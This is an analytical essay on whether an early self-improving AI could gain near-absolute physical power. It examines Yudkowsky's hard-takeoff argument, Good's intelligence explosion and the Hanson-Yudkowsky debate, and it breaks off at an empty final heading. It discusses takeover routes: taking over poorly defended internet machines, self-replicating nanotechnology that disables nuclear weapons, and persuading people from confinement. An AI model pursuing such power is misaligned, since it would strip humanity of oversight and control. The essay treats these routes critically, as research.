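# Whether an early self-improving AI could gain near-absolute physical power through rapid recursive self-improvement

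## The 2001 claim and the ideas behind it

In June 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that the first machine to become smarter than people by improving itself would have "at least in potential, nearly absolute physical power over our world." The prediction appears in his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a document of almost three hundred pages on how to build an AI that stays benevolent however powerful it becomes. The institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, meant to build such an AI itself, so how much power it would have was a practical question.

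The prediction rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Yudkowsky expected this process to run extremely fast once it got going. He wrote that the potential for absolute power was unavoidable because it was "a direct consequence of the maximum potential speed of self-improvement."

He pictured a single AI that would rise very quickly to superintelligence, far exceeding the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. It would then reach advanced technology along "the minimum-time material trajectory", the quickest physical route from an idea to a working device. He chiefly had in mind molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that could build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely, possibly including copies of themselves. Whether anyone can build such machines is still disputed.

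Yudkowsky worked from this picture partly out of caution. He pointed out that a cautious revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious structural design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster assumes that AI will improve slowly, with human help, in an economy it depends on, and that someone can shut it down if an early version goes wrong. A cautious designer has to assume that AI will become superintelligent within weeks or hours and have its own nanotechnology, and that there will be no second chance after a serious mistake.

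But he also wrote that he visualised an ultrarapid rise "because I think it's actually the most likely scenario." In his list of design assumptions, a single AI is the optimistic assumption, and the cautious one is many AIs with differing goals, any one of which might do severe damage. His claim that the first such AI would have no rivals was therefore a forecast rather than a safety precaution.

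The words "at least in potential" limit the claim to what the AI could do. Yudkowsky argued that an entity might hold absolute physical power without ever using it, and that holding such power is different from ruling people as a dictator does. He hoped for a benevolent AI, which he called a Transition Guide, that would develop nanotechnology safely and guide humanity through the upheaval. Some people had told him that no benevolent AI would take so much power, even temporarily. He answered that people fear power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI need not share that tendency. The claim about power does not depend on who is right about this, because it would apply equally to a hostile AI.

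### Good's intelligence explosion

By then, the idea of runaway improvement was more than thirty-five years old. It goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good had tried out the material in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note on the paper, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces.

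In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit.

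Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also believed that human survival depended on building one soon. His famous paragraph on the intelligence explosion does not specify how fast it would happen or what the machines would do to the physical world.

Later writers took the paragraph as their starting point. The novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument in *The Singularity*. Yudkowsky opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later, more technical treatment, with the same quotation.

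### Seed AI, then and now

Yudkowsky added the idea of a seed AI, a program designed from the start to understand and rewrite itself, which might set off the explosion. The term appears in the table of contents for *Coding A Transhuman AI* that Yudkowsky (1998) circulated to a mailing list in September 1998. A year later, in the post *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it.

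The word "seed" fits because the program would start out less intelligent than a person. It would redesign itself to become more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it had passed the human level. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) notes that computer scientists had dreamed of software that improves itself since the field began. Yudkowsky had one real precedent, a program called Eurisko by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb, each a small piece of code. Some of the rules altered other rules, including the rules that did the altering. Many of the altered rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded those and kept running. It had no general intelligence and could not program itself to work in new subject areas.

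In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) used three quantities to explain why a better Eurisko should take off where the original had stalled. Power is the AI's computing hardware, efficiency is how much intelligence its code gets out of that hardware, and intelligence is the result of the two. Intelligence includes programming skill, so a more intelligent AI can write more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware.

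The outcome then depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. If the gains shrink quickly, the process stalls at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If every gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large, the process keeps itself going, and he called the level at which this begins the Transcend Point. He expected the AI to stall when it could tune its code but did not yet understand its overall design. After that he expected "a sharp snap upwards" that would start below human level and pass it rapidly. Eventually the AI would also be able to improve its hardware, by designing better circuits or helping with nanotechnology, and the added computing power would feed further self-improvement.

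He offered these claims as educated guesses. He allowed that an AI might get stuck at about the human level if the hardware and the code happened to balance there, but for no more than ten years. The essay was a reply to critics, including the philosopher Max More and the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he kept arguing about speed for many years.

The seed AI of 2001 is a program that edits its own code, but the loop that people discuss in 2026 is different. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose abilities rest on billions of numbers set during training rather than written by hand. Such a system ordinarily helps to make its successor instead of editing itself. It does this by writing software for the training run, carrying out experiments, and producing or grading the examples from which the next model will learn. A Scientific American article that discusses Good's idea points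 to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, coding systems that can work independently. The successor then helps to make the model after it. The time that one cycle takes, such as designing and training the next model, is the loop's generation time. A new model has to be trained before it can be used, whereas an edit to source code might take effect at once.

Good's older version is the closer match in this respect. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, so his argument did not require a machine that rewrote itself.

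### Takeoff and what was to follow it

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A hard, or fast, takeoff lasts hours to weeks, which is too fast for people or rivals to respond. In a gradual, or slow, takeoff, somewhat weaker AI transforms the economy before superintelligence arrives.

Yudkowsky's use of "hard takeoff" varied a little. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, a hard takeoff takes "days or hours", and in the table of design assumptions it takes weeks or hours. He contrasted it with a slow takeoff lasting months or years, which many later writers would still call fast. In August 2001 he defined the term without a timescale. According to *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a hard takeoff means that the AI has begun a process of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI is well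 past human intelligence. He added that it need not begin as soon as an AI starts to modify its code. He guessed that it would begin once the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence, but significantly before it equalled a human overall.

He gave several reasons for expecting speed. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire; he compared the two-gigahertz chips of the day with neurons that fire about 200 times a second. An AI can also take on more hardware, which a brain cannot. And he thought that the point where takeoff becomes possible depends only on the available computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its own code. A long delay in inventing AI therefore makes the eventual takeoff more abrupt, because computers will have improved in the meantime. The AI will then reach the threshold at a lower level of intelligence and improve faster from there.

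Yudkowsky meant the short timescales literally enough to recommend a safety device for any self-improving program, even a primitive one. The program would count its own improvements. If it normally made 1,000 a day, then 50,000 within 24 hours should raise an alarm and halt further self-improvement. The count had to be checked at every improvement, since an hourly check might come too late. He knew nearly every such alarm would be false.

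Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to gain physical power quickly, and he described this most fully in an earlier text, *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). There he proposed building a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would otherwise destroy humanity first. Under the plan, the institute would keep a small laboratory in its basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to use this equipment to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. The first devices would then copy themselves and spread quietly, and probably within hours there would be enough of them to disable the world's nuclear weapons. He remarked that he was no expert on nanotechnology and "could be totally off base". He later marked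 much of the plan as obsolete, though the changes he listed concerned how to develop the AI and organise the work.

The 2001 version is more compact. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into working shapes, and someone who could predict the folding could design molecular machine parts. Commercial laboratories already made DNA to order, and others turned DNA into protein. Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI that solved the folding problem would therefore have nanotechnology as soon as two laboratories had filled its orders. He doubted that it would even need to do this. He thought an intelligence beyond the human level was "enormous power", with or without special technology, and that people could not foresee what it would find to do.

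### The argument in five links

Taken apart, the 2001 passage is a chain of five claims, and the conclusion draws on all of them.

1. The AI can do the research that improves it. For a seed AI this means understanding and rewriting its own code. For present-day systems it means doing the work of the people who design, train and test new models.

2. The gains compound very fast. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, and the climb from about human level to superintelligence takes hours or weeks.

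3. Greater intelligence soon yields powerful new technology. Problems that have held human scientists up for decades give way to better reasoning, without long waits for experiments. Protein folding was Yudkowsky's example.

4. That technology soon becomes large physical capacity. A design, or a single working device, has little effect on the world until there are enough machines, materials and energy behind it. Yudkowsky expected devices that copy themselves to supply these.

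5. Nobody else has comparable means in time. Governments, companies and other AIs neither catch up with the first AI nor stop it while they still can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave such a position the name decisive strategic advantage: a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

Good's 1965 paragraph contains the first link and part of the second. He describes each machine designing a better one but does not say how long this process would take. His remark about the last invention comes close to the third link. Yudkowsky added the fourth and fifth by introducing self-copying nanotechnology and assuming that a single AI would get there first.

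## What has to be true for the conclusion to follow

Yudkowsky called the AI's power "unavoidable" because of a single quantity, the maximum potential speed of self-improvement. Even if he was right about that quantity, the conclusion does not follow from it. Self-improvement may run far below its maximum speed, and a machine that thinks very fast may still have little control over the physical world.

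### A maximum speed is an upper bound

Yudkowsky's comparison of chips with neurons puts an upper limit on how much faster than a brain an AI could think. His figures give a ratio of ten million to one, at which a year's thinking would take about three seconds. But a program may need a great many chip cycles to do what a brain does in one round of firing, and it may spend most of its time waiting for test results. A forecast of self-improvement therefore also needs an estimate of how close to the limit the process would run.

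A faster mind is not necessarily a more intelligent one. An AI that was only faster would reach human conclusions sooner but might not reach better ones. Chalmers treats a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster hardware that lets them design the next generation sooner, as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also separates the two.

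The ceiling would matter more if something drove the process towards it, and Chalmers thinks self-improvement might. Physics rules out infinite speed and infinite intelligence, but if each generation of machines builds a better one, the process might push both to their physical limits. He thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* illustrates how much room there may be above us by imagining an AI that behaves like ten trillion unusually smart people working together, each at a hundred times human speed. It would not know everything, but it would be far more capable than humanity. However, the imagined AI also has trillions of remotely operated robot bodies, and Yudkowsky has to explain where such physical capacity comes from.

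Yudkowsky described superfast intelligence and powerful material technologies as "lower bounds" on what would follow. He thought people could foresee at least this much, and that a mind beyond the human level would probably find more. He based this on "the near-certainty of technical feasibility". But feasibility only establishes what someone could eventually build. His argument also depends on how soon an AI could build it, because if developing nanotechnology took thirty years, everyone else would have that time to respond.

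### From fast thought to physical power

Chalmers offers a way to state the second gap exactly. Suppose some ability G amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can build a system with proportionately more again. Programming skill might be an example. Let H be another ability that people care about. In his terms, G "loosely tracks" H if, for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. If both conditions hold, and nothing stops the systems from using their abilities, G will explode and so will H.

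Chalmers's examples of an ability that people care about (H) include doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world. Most such abilities do not amplify themselves, so they explode only if they correlate with one that does, and Chalmers leaves open how strongly they correlate. He relaxes the condition in a way that helps Yudkowsky. The self-amplifying ability need not bring H directly if it enables the AI to create systems that have H, as when an AI without hands designs machines that have them.

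However, the definition of tracking has no time limit, so it would hold even if physical capacity arrived decades after the reasoning that made it possible. Yudkowsky already concedes that some physical steps take time when he writes of "the minimum-time material trajectory". Suppose human researchers would need ten years to develop a technology, four for thinking and six for experiments and construction. An AI that could think instantly would still need the six years, unless better reasoning also removed the need for most of the experiments (the third link) and the AI could build very quickly (the fourth).

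The fifth link is necessary because an actor's power over the world depends on what its rivals have. A fleet of self-copying machines might give its owner near-absolute power if nobody else had anything similar, but much less if ten rivals had their own fleets.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, also lists the move from an intelligence explosion to a decisive strategic advantage as a separate proposition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), similarly split "intelligence" into capability and power. They expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations even when AI is very advanced. Someone who takes this view can accept the first two links and still reject the conclusion.

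### Possibility, prediction and precaution

The claim about near-absolute power has at least three readings. It may mean that the AI could gain such power, that it probably would, or that designers should plan as if it would. Each reading requires different evidence.

To show that such a gain of power is possible, someone has to describe a route through all five links that breaks no law of nature. This reading is the easiest to defend, but we can infer little from it about what will happen, since it is also possible that the AI stalls. The word "could" is also ambiguous. A pianist on a desert island without a piano could play a sonata only in the sense of having the skill. Chalmers similarly says that a shortage of resources may prevent a system from using a capacity, or may mean that it never had the capacity, and that the line between the two is blurry. An AI that has designed a nanofactory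 but has no laboratory is in the pianist's position. Yudkowsky would answer that it could get the use of a laboratory within days if it wanted to. That may be so, but it is a claim about how the world would respond, and it needs its own evidence.

Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "will have" this power, if only in potential. That is a prediction, so supporting it requires estimates of how much each round of improvement yields, how long it takes to run experiments and build factories, and how far the leader is ahead of the next competitor. Showing that the outcome is "unavoidable" would require ruling out every other outcome as well.

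The precautionary reading requires much less confidence about what will happen, but the chance of an AI gaining this much power must still be too large to ignore, and a failure must be very harmful. The preparations also have to be affordable and should not make things worse if the AI turns out to be weaker than feared.

### Planning for a very powerful AI

Yudkowsky set out the precautionary case in two tables of "conservative" assumptions. The main one contrasts what a cautious forecaster assumes with what a cautious designer of friendly AI assumes. In paraphrase:

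| Cautious forecaster | Cautious designer |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement is slow and needs human help or real-world experience | The AI redesigns itself rapidly, without either |
| Takeoff needs roughly human-level intelligence | A self-modifying program without general intelligence can start the process |
| The AI passes the human level after months or years | It becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours |
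| Its friendliness has to survive minor changes in how it thinks | Its friendliness has to survive drastic changes |
| It depends on the world economy and has to cooperate with people | It has its own nanotechnology, and nobody can count on bargaining with it |
| Someone can switch off the first version if it goes wrong | The first version must contain no error that people cannot recover from |

The other table adds buggy software, error-prone hardware, an AI whose thinking people cannot inspect, and programmers who have made fundamental philosophical mistakes.

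The best argument for working from the right-hand column is that an AI that stays friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably stay friendly when it runs a city's traffic lights, while the reverse may not hold. Yudkowsky's analogy is that a minivan can cross a bridge designed for armour-plated tanks, but a tank may not be able to cross a bridge designed for minivans.

He also wrote that a traffic-control AI could affect the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians, whereas an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions of people and humanity's entire future, so a 0.1% chance of the second should weigh as much as a 100% chance of the first. These figures are consistent, since six billion people were then alive and a 0.1% chance of affecting all of them is equivalent to the certainty of affecting six million. So even a reader who thought his forecast very unlikely would have a reason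 to prepare for it.

A later version of the argument omits the arithmetic. The entry *Omnipotence test for AI safety* on Arbital, a website that hosts much of Yudkowsky's later writing on the subject, asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If it would do something terrible, the design has a bug, however unlikely the situation. If NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its software and blow up a rocket, it would fix the software even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. On this view, guesses about what an AI cannot do may support a second line of defence, such as shielding its computers from outside signals, but the AI's safety should not depend on those guesses.

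The arithmetic can justify almost anything. Once the stakes include all future generations, the probability can be far smaller without changing the answer. If a thousand trillion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting them all counts as much as the certainty of affecting a million people today. It is easy to invent scenarios with stakes that large, but nobody can estimate probabilities that small. Different scenarios may also justify opposite actions. Delaying AI might leave more time to make it safe, but in Yudkowsky's view it would also make the takeoff more abrupt and risk a nanotechnology war before AI arrives.

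*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defends the view that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, but concedes that a demanding form of moral realism would defeat the argument if true. It argues that this possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe but not to zero, so a risk remains. By that standard, hardly any evidence could count against a claim that something is a risk. Chalmers draws a more modest conclusion from a small chance of an intelligence explosion, that people would do well to think about what form it might take and whether they can influence it.

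Yudkowsky said he was not "a strictly arithmetical utilitarian" and took from the calculation only the lesson that planners should consider stakes as well as probabilities. He also warned that designers can always make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. For example, he was not sure that any programming or training could shape what the program became after takeoff if it were stupid enough at the start. He recommended overdesign especially where it "costs very little".

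Where the omnipotence test is hard to meet, the likelihood of the scenario matters again. In a comment on the test, one critic asks whether an AI made of many interacting parts has to stay safe if a single part becomes omniscient. The critic would welcome such a guarantee but thinks it ambitious, and says its usefulness depends on how plausible such large gaps in ability between parts are.

The precautionary case is therefore reasonable when the safeguards require few resources, but it does not support the forecast. The fast climb, advanced technology and drastic imbalance of power in the right-hand column are assumptions, and preparing for them is not evidence that they will happen.

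### Having power and using it

Predicting what an AI will be able to do is different from predicting what it will do. Yudkowsky distinguished absolute physical power from a dictator's power over people, and noted that an AI that never used its physical power would be "effectively nonexistent to us".

Yudkowsky's more practical example was the Sysop Scenario, in which a friendly superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space. The system would make it impossible to kill or harm people without their consent, and would otherwise leave them alone. Someone who hated interference could do whatever he liked with his own property, and might never notice the system unless he tried to turn some of that property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. Yudkowsky saw no good reason for a friendly AI not to acquire as much material power as it could, as fast as it could,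 but he said this depended strictly on the premise that power corrupts only humans.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects that such power would be bad for people even if the AI never abused it. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. In this sense, even a kind owner dominates a pet. Governments can be compatible with freedom because citizens can contest their decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow them, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

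Yudkowsky had made a similar point about people. He wrote that among humans, the only practical way to maximise freedom is to ensure that no one has the ability to interfere with you. He made an exception for AI because it need not share the human tendency to abuse power, but Sparrow holds that the ability to interfere is enough to make people unfree.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to want a perfectly good God not to exist, because God could interfere at will and people could not remove God from power. Anyone who would welcome such a God therefore has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. The reply has less force for readers who are content to apply the conclusion to God. Both philosophers assume for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have such power, and they disagree about whether people should welcome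 it.

Whether an AI could gain near-absolute power is a separate question from whether it would want to, and answering one does not settle the other. Many arguments that AI is dangerous rely on the instrumental convergence thesis to explain why it would want power. The thesis holds that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of this thesis and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. If that is right, an important argument about motive fails, but the five links are unaffected because they concern what an AI could do.

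### Multiplying the links

The prediction requires all five links to hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding and the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So a reader who finds every step convincing may still have to conclude that the whole argument probably fails.

But the links are not independent. If intelligence is extremely useful for solving technical problems, several links become more likely together. An AI that improves very fast also gives its rivals less time to catch up. If self-improvement is easy and depends on widely known methods, however, the first link is more likely to hold but the fifth is less likely, because competitors can do the same. Similarly, if robots and automated factories are already in use everywhere, they would help the AI build things, but they would also help its rivals.

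These connections can greatly change the chance that all five links hold. Suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable to Yudkowsky's argument, in which case each link has a 95% chance of holding, or unfavourable, in which case each has a 65% chance. Each link then has an 80% chance overall. If the links are independent within each kind of world, the chance that all five hold is about 77% in the favourable one and 12% in the unfavourable one, which averages to 44%. If the links always held or failed together, the chance would be 80%. If exactly one link always failed, with each equally likely to be the one that did, it would be zero.

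The correct method is to estimate each link's probability assuming that all the earlier ones have held. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver to show that this is difficult. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver had apparently not allowed for how much passing four stages would reveal about Trump's strength.

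Arbital gives further reasons why such products tend to come out too low. People prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. Splitting each of Yudkowsky's five links into two steps, with an 80% chance for each step, would cut the result from 33% to 11% without any new evidence. People also overlook alternative routes. For example, an AI might gain enormous power by persuading people to act for it, without inventing any new technology. Yudkowsky thought that a hostile superintelligence would probably mean a total loss for humanity even if it were locked in a basement with only a text terminal. The 33% is therefore an estimate for one route to near-absolute power, and the chance of reaching it by any route could be higher.

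Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method, but avoiding it risks the opposite error. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) works through a many-step argument of this kind and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at over 10%. It points out that squeezing an argument into very few premises can hide how many things have to go right. The single premise "the AI will develop nanotechnology" requires a design that works, experiments that confirm it, equipment precise enough to make the first device, and a supply of energy and materials for the rest. A reader who gives the whole premise a probability of 80% may have overlooked some of these requirements.

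## How the speed of takeoff was argued from 1998 to 2025

People were arguing about the second link, a climb from about human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks, before the 2001 claim was made. The dispute began with how fast a seed AI could improve. It soon also covered the fifth link, whether one AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world while improving.

### Jumps and bottlenecks in 1998

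In September 1998 Yudkowsky defended his expectations for seed AI on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Robin Hanson asked why an isolated AI should find a long run of large, easy improvements to itself when humans and their economies never had. He gave three reasons for doubt, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply. First, more intelligent creatures are better at making any particular improvement, but they make the easy and valuable ones first, leaving harder ones. Second, growth is social, because the members of an economy improve together. Third, big wins are rare, so most growth comes from many small improvements.

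Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI would improve in sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks, with slow, steady progress only when people intervened or added computing power. He saw the same pattern even where nothing was improving itself. In his reading, evolution had made little progress for long periods and then advanced suddenly, most recently with the Cro-Magnons (early modern humans). He also thought AI research had produced a few big successes among many failures. He expected progress to be even more uneven when a process improved itself than when one process improved another.

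Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone should be able to write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Two days after his first answer, Yudkowsky summarised five AI systems in a sentence or so each. He described the insight behind neural networks as catching a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He added that the essence of general relativity also fits into two sentences, though understanding them takes years. That example supports Hanson's position as much as Yudkowsky's, because the years go into learning the physics and mathematics around the two sentences. Yudkowsky agreed that this background contains a great many small insights.

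Hanson also pointed out that past breakthroughs had raised the rate of growth without causing a sudden jump in the level of anything. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had made people more intelligent, and their intelligence had then improved culture and increased the population, but it had not improved evolution or itself. A self-improving AI would improve its own intelligence. He expressed this difference as y′ = P(y), in which the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. He said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow this equation, which he meant only to show why the comparison with human history failed.

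When Hanson asked what Yudkowsky's forecast of speed rested on, Yudkowsky said that he had designed the system and that this was how he thought it would work. A design that nobody has built is weak evidence about how fast it would run, and Yudkowsky did not claim certainty. Hanson's evidence also had a gap, because every case of growth he could cite involved brains that stayed the same.

### Recursion and the history of optimisation

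Ten years later the two men resumed the argument on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their nickname for very rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky now separated two claims: that AI would at some point become enormously more capable within weeks or hours, and that this gain would be local, happening inside one project. He noted that most critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the locality.

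Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff from the history of what he called optimisation, the production of designs that would be wildly improbable by chance, such as a working car. Only two processes on Earth had produced such designs in quantity, natural selection and human thought, and he held that neither had been able to do much to improve its own workings. Cats did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and people invented science without changing the structure of their brains. A few innovations had altered the process itself, such as sex in biology and writing in human history, and he thought that each had begun a faster epoch.

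An AI that could rewrite itself would be different because it could change every part of the process. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI asked to find a better way to store and retrieve memories. To the AI, this is an ordinary programming problem. But if it solves the problem, it can use the new method in its own memory and then approach every later problem, including its next self-improvement, with a better mind.

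Hanson reasoned that if changes to the optimising process matter most, the biggest accelerations in the past should coincide with them. He saw five dramatic events in the fossil record, of which perhaps two, the first cells and the first sexually reproducing complex cells, were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. In human history, growth had accelerated sharply with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, by similar factors each time. Farming began at roughly the same time as writing, but few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Hanson therefore doubted that an AI's ability to change its own workings would have such a dramatic effect, since it might lack the wisdom to change them usefully.

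Yudkowsky objected to the measure because a better design need not increase the quantity of anything. For example, a new kind of wolf might burn 10% more energy and hunt 20% better, but once it had replaced the old kind there would be fewer wolves, because the supply of rabbits is fixed. He wanted to measure how fast new designs replace old ones. His point holds for wolves, but it made his theory harder to check. Hanson asked why the next change of this kind should cause a visible acceleration if past ones had not.

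Yudkowsky had further reasons to expect a sudden rise. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might gain much more computing power by renting it or by taking over badly defended machines on the internet, which might make its improvement self-sustaining. A successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas the brains of human ancestors took five million years to grow about fivefold. He also expected a jump when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

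Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement would either die out or explode. A moderate pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to passing through a keyhole. One reader replied that a moderate pace needs no such precision, because growth that feeds on itself can compound at 2% a year as easily as at 2% an hour, so the feedback alone does not establish the speed. Yudkowsky accepted that he could not calculate the course of a takeoff and said he was making only a qualitative prediction. Without an estimate of the rate, however, it is hard to see how he could exclude a takeoff of several years.

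Some of his colleagues were more cautious about the same reasoning. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, argued that a rapid cascade of improvements could come from a large population of AIs running faster than people. She judged the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff to be small, "although non-negligible".

### The case for many small improvements

Hanson expected AI to transform the world the way farming and industry had. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view this way: many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention builds on earlier ones, as steam engines did on gears and railways did on steam engines.

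Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has chosen a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret, use each version to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, then described a real case that came close to it. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make a team better at improving its own computer tools. By 1968 his group could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Yet the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the group broke up.

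Hanson thought Engelbart's failure showed that a few key insights are seldom enough. Good tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even after seeing a demonstration of modern software. Yudkowsky thought the loop had been too weak, because Engelbart's tools helped people work but could not improve the brains that did most of the thinking.

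The two also drew opposite lessons from Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko had been Yudkowsky's precedent for seed AI. Lenat had concluded that AI mainly lacked knowledge, and he went on to Cyc, a project to encode common sense as a vast number of separate statements. Hanson admired Cyc and took Lenat's change of direction seriously. If what an AI knows matters more than how its mind works, redesigning the mind will not produce an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He wrote that someone could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but the animal would still not know that Paris is the capital of France.

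Yudkowsky could be right about Cyc and still be wrong about takeoff. Modern language models learn from huge amounts of text instead of hand-written statements. Their makers did not need Lenat's method, but they did need a great deal of content, so the models' success supports part of each man's case.

In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds with cities. New York is valuable because of how it is organised, but nobody fully understands that organisation. In principle, someone with a brilliant theory of cities might build a far better one, attract everybody to it, and use the profits to improve the theory further. No one worries about this, because cities work well by getting many details right. Hanson thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could know enough to redesign one all at once. The comparison is weaker for software than for brains, because a programmer,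 unlike a city planner, can copy an AI, change one part and test the result thousands of times.

### Locality

Hanson thought AI could change the world quickly by ordinary standards. He had estimated elsewhere that, once machines could replace human workers, the world economy might double every month to every year. But he disputed the idea that one project could outgrow everyone else. If the participants in an economy grow together, the whole economy can grow explosively without giving anyone near-absolute power.

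To judge how local a takeoff would be, Hanson asked what makes the best competitor in a race much better than the next. Leads grow if early wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink if competitors can copy one another, share technical standards, or need to buy from one another. The first successful form of life appears to have eliminated every other form on Earth. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over their neighbours, which Hanson thought was mainly because information had become far easier to copy. He expected information about the next great innovation to leak to competitors too.

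Yudkowsky agreed that all of Hanson's factors mattered, but he thought AI improvements would be hard to copy. Two AIs with different designs would store what they had learned in incompatible forms. In 2008, programmers starting a new AI system could get raw data from others, but they almost never bought ready-made knowledge, since it was easier to let the system learn from scratch. Changes to an AI's code would be at least as hard to transfer. An AI could easily install an improvement in itself, but selling it to an AI with a different design would take a lot of work, so the AI that made the improvement would keep the benefits and the further improvements they led to.

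He allowed for one kind of AI that could overcome this barrier, one that understood the theory of AI well enough to adapt other systems' improvements to its own design. But such an AI could also improve itself, so AIs could trade improvements only if many of them reached this level before any one took off.

Hanson's economy of AIs might consist of many specialised systems that buy services from one another, as companies do. Yudkowsky doubted that this could work at a human level of ability, because a human skill such as biological research draws on many general abilities. He compared building only that skill to having a world economy that could manufacture toasters but no other appliances.

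The argument from incompatible designs depended on the field staying as it was. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that improvements would not spread between projects if a takeoff began in anything like the world of 2008. Since then, most leading developers have adopted versions of one design, the transformer, so they can use each other's ideas more easily than he assumed, though they can still keep their trained models secret.

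Yudkowsky did not think a shared takeoff would save humanity. If AIs traded improvements only among themselves, people would be like a country that can adopt none of the new technologies. That would be a disaster for humanity, but it differs from the outcome he described in 2001 because no single AI would hold the power.

### Returns on thinking

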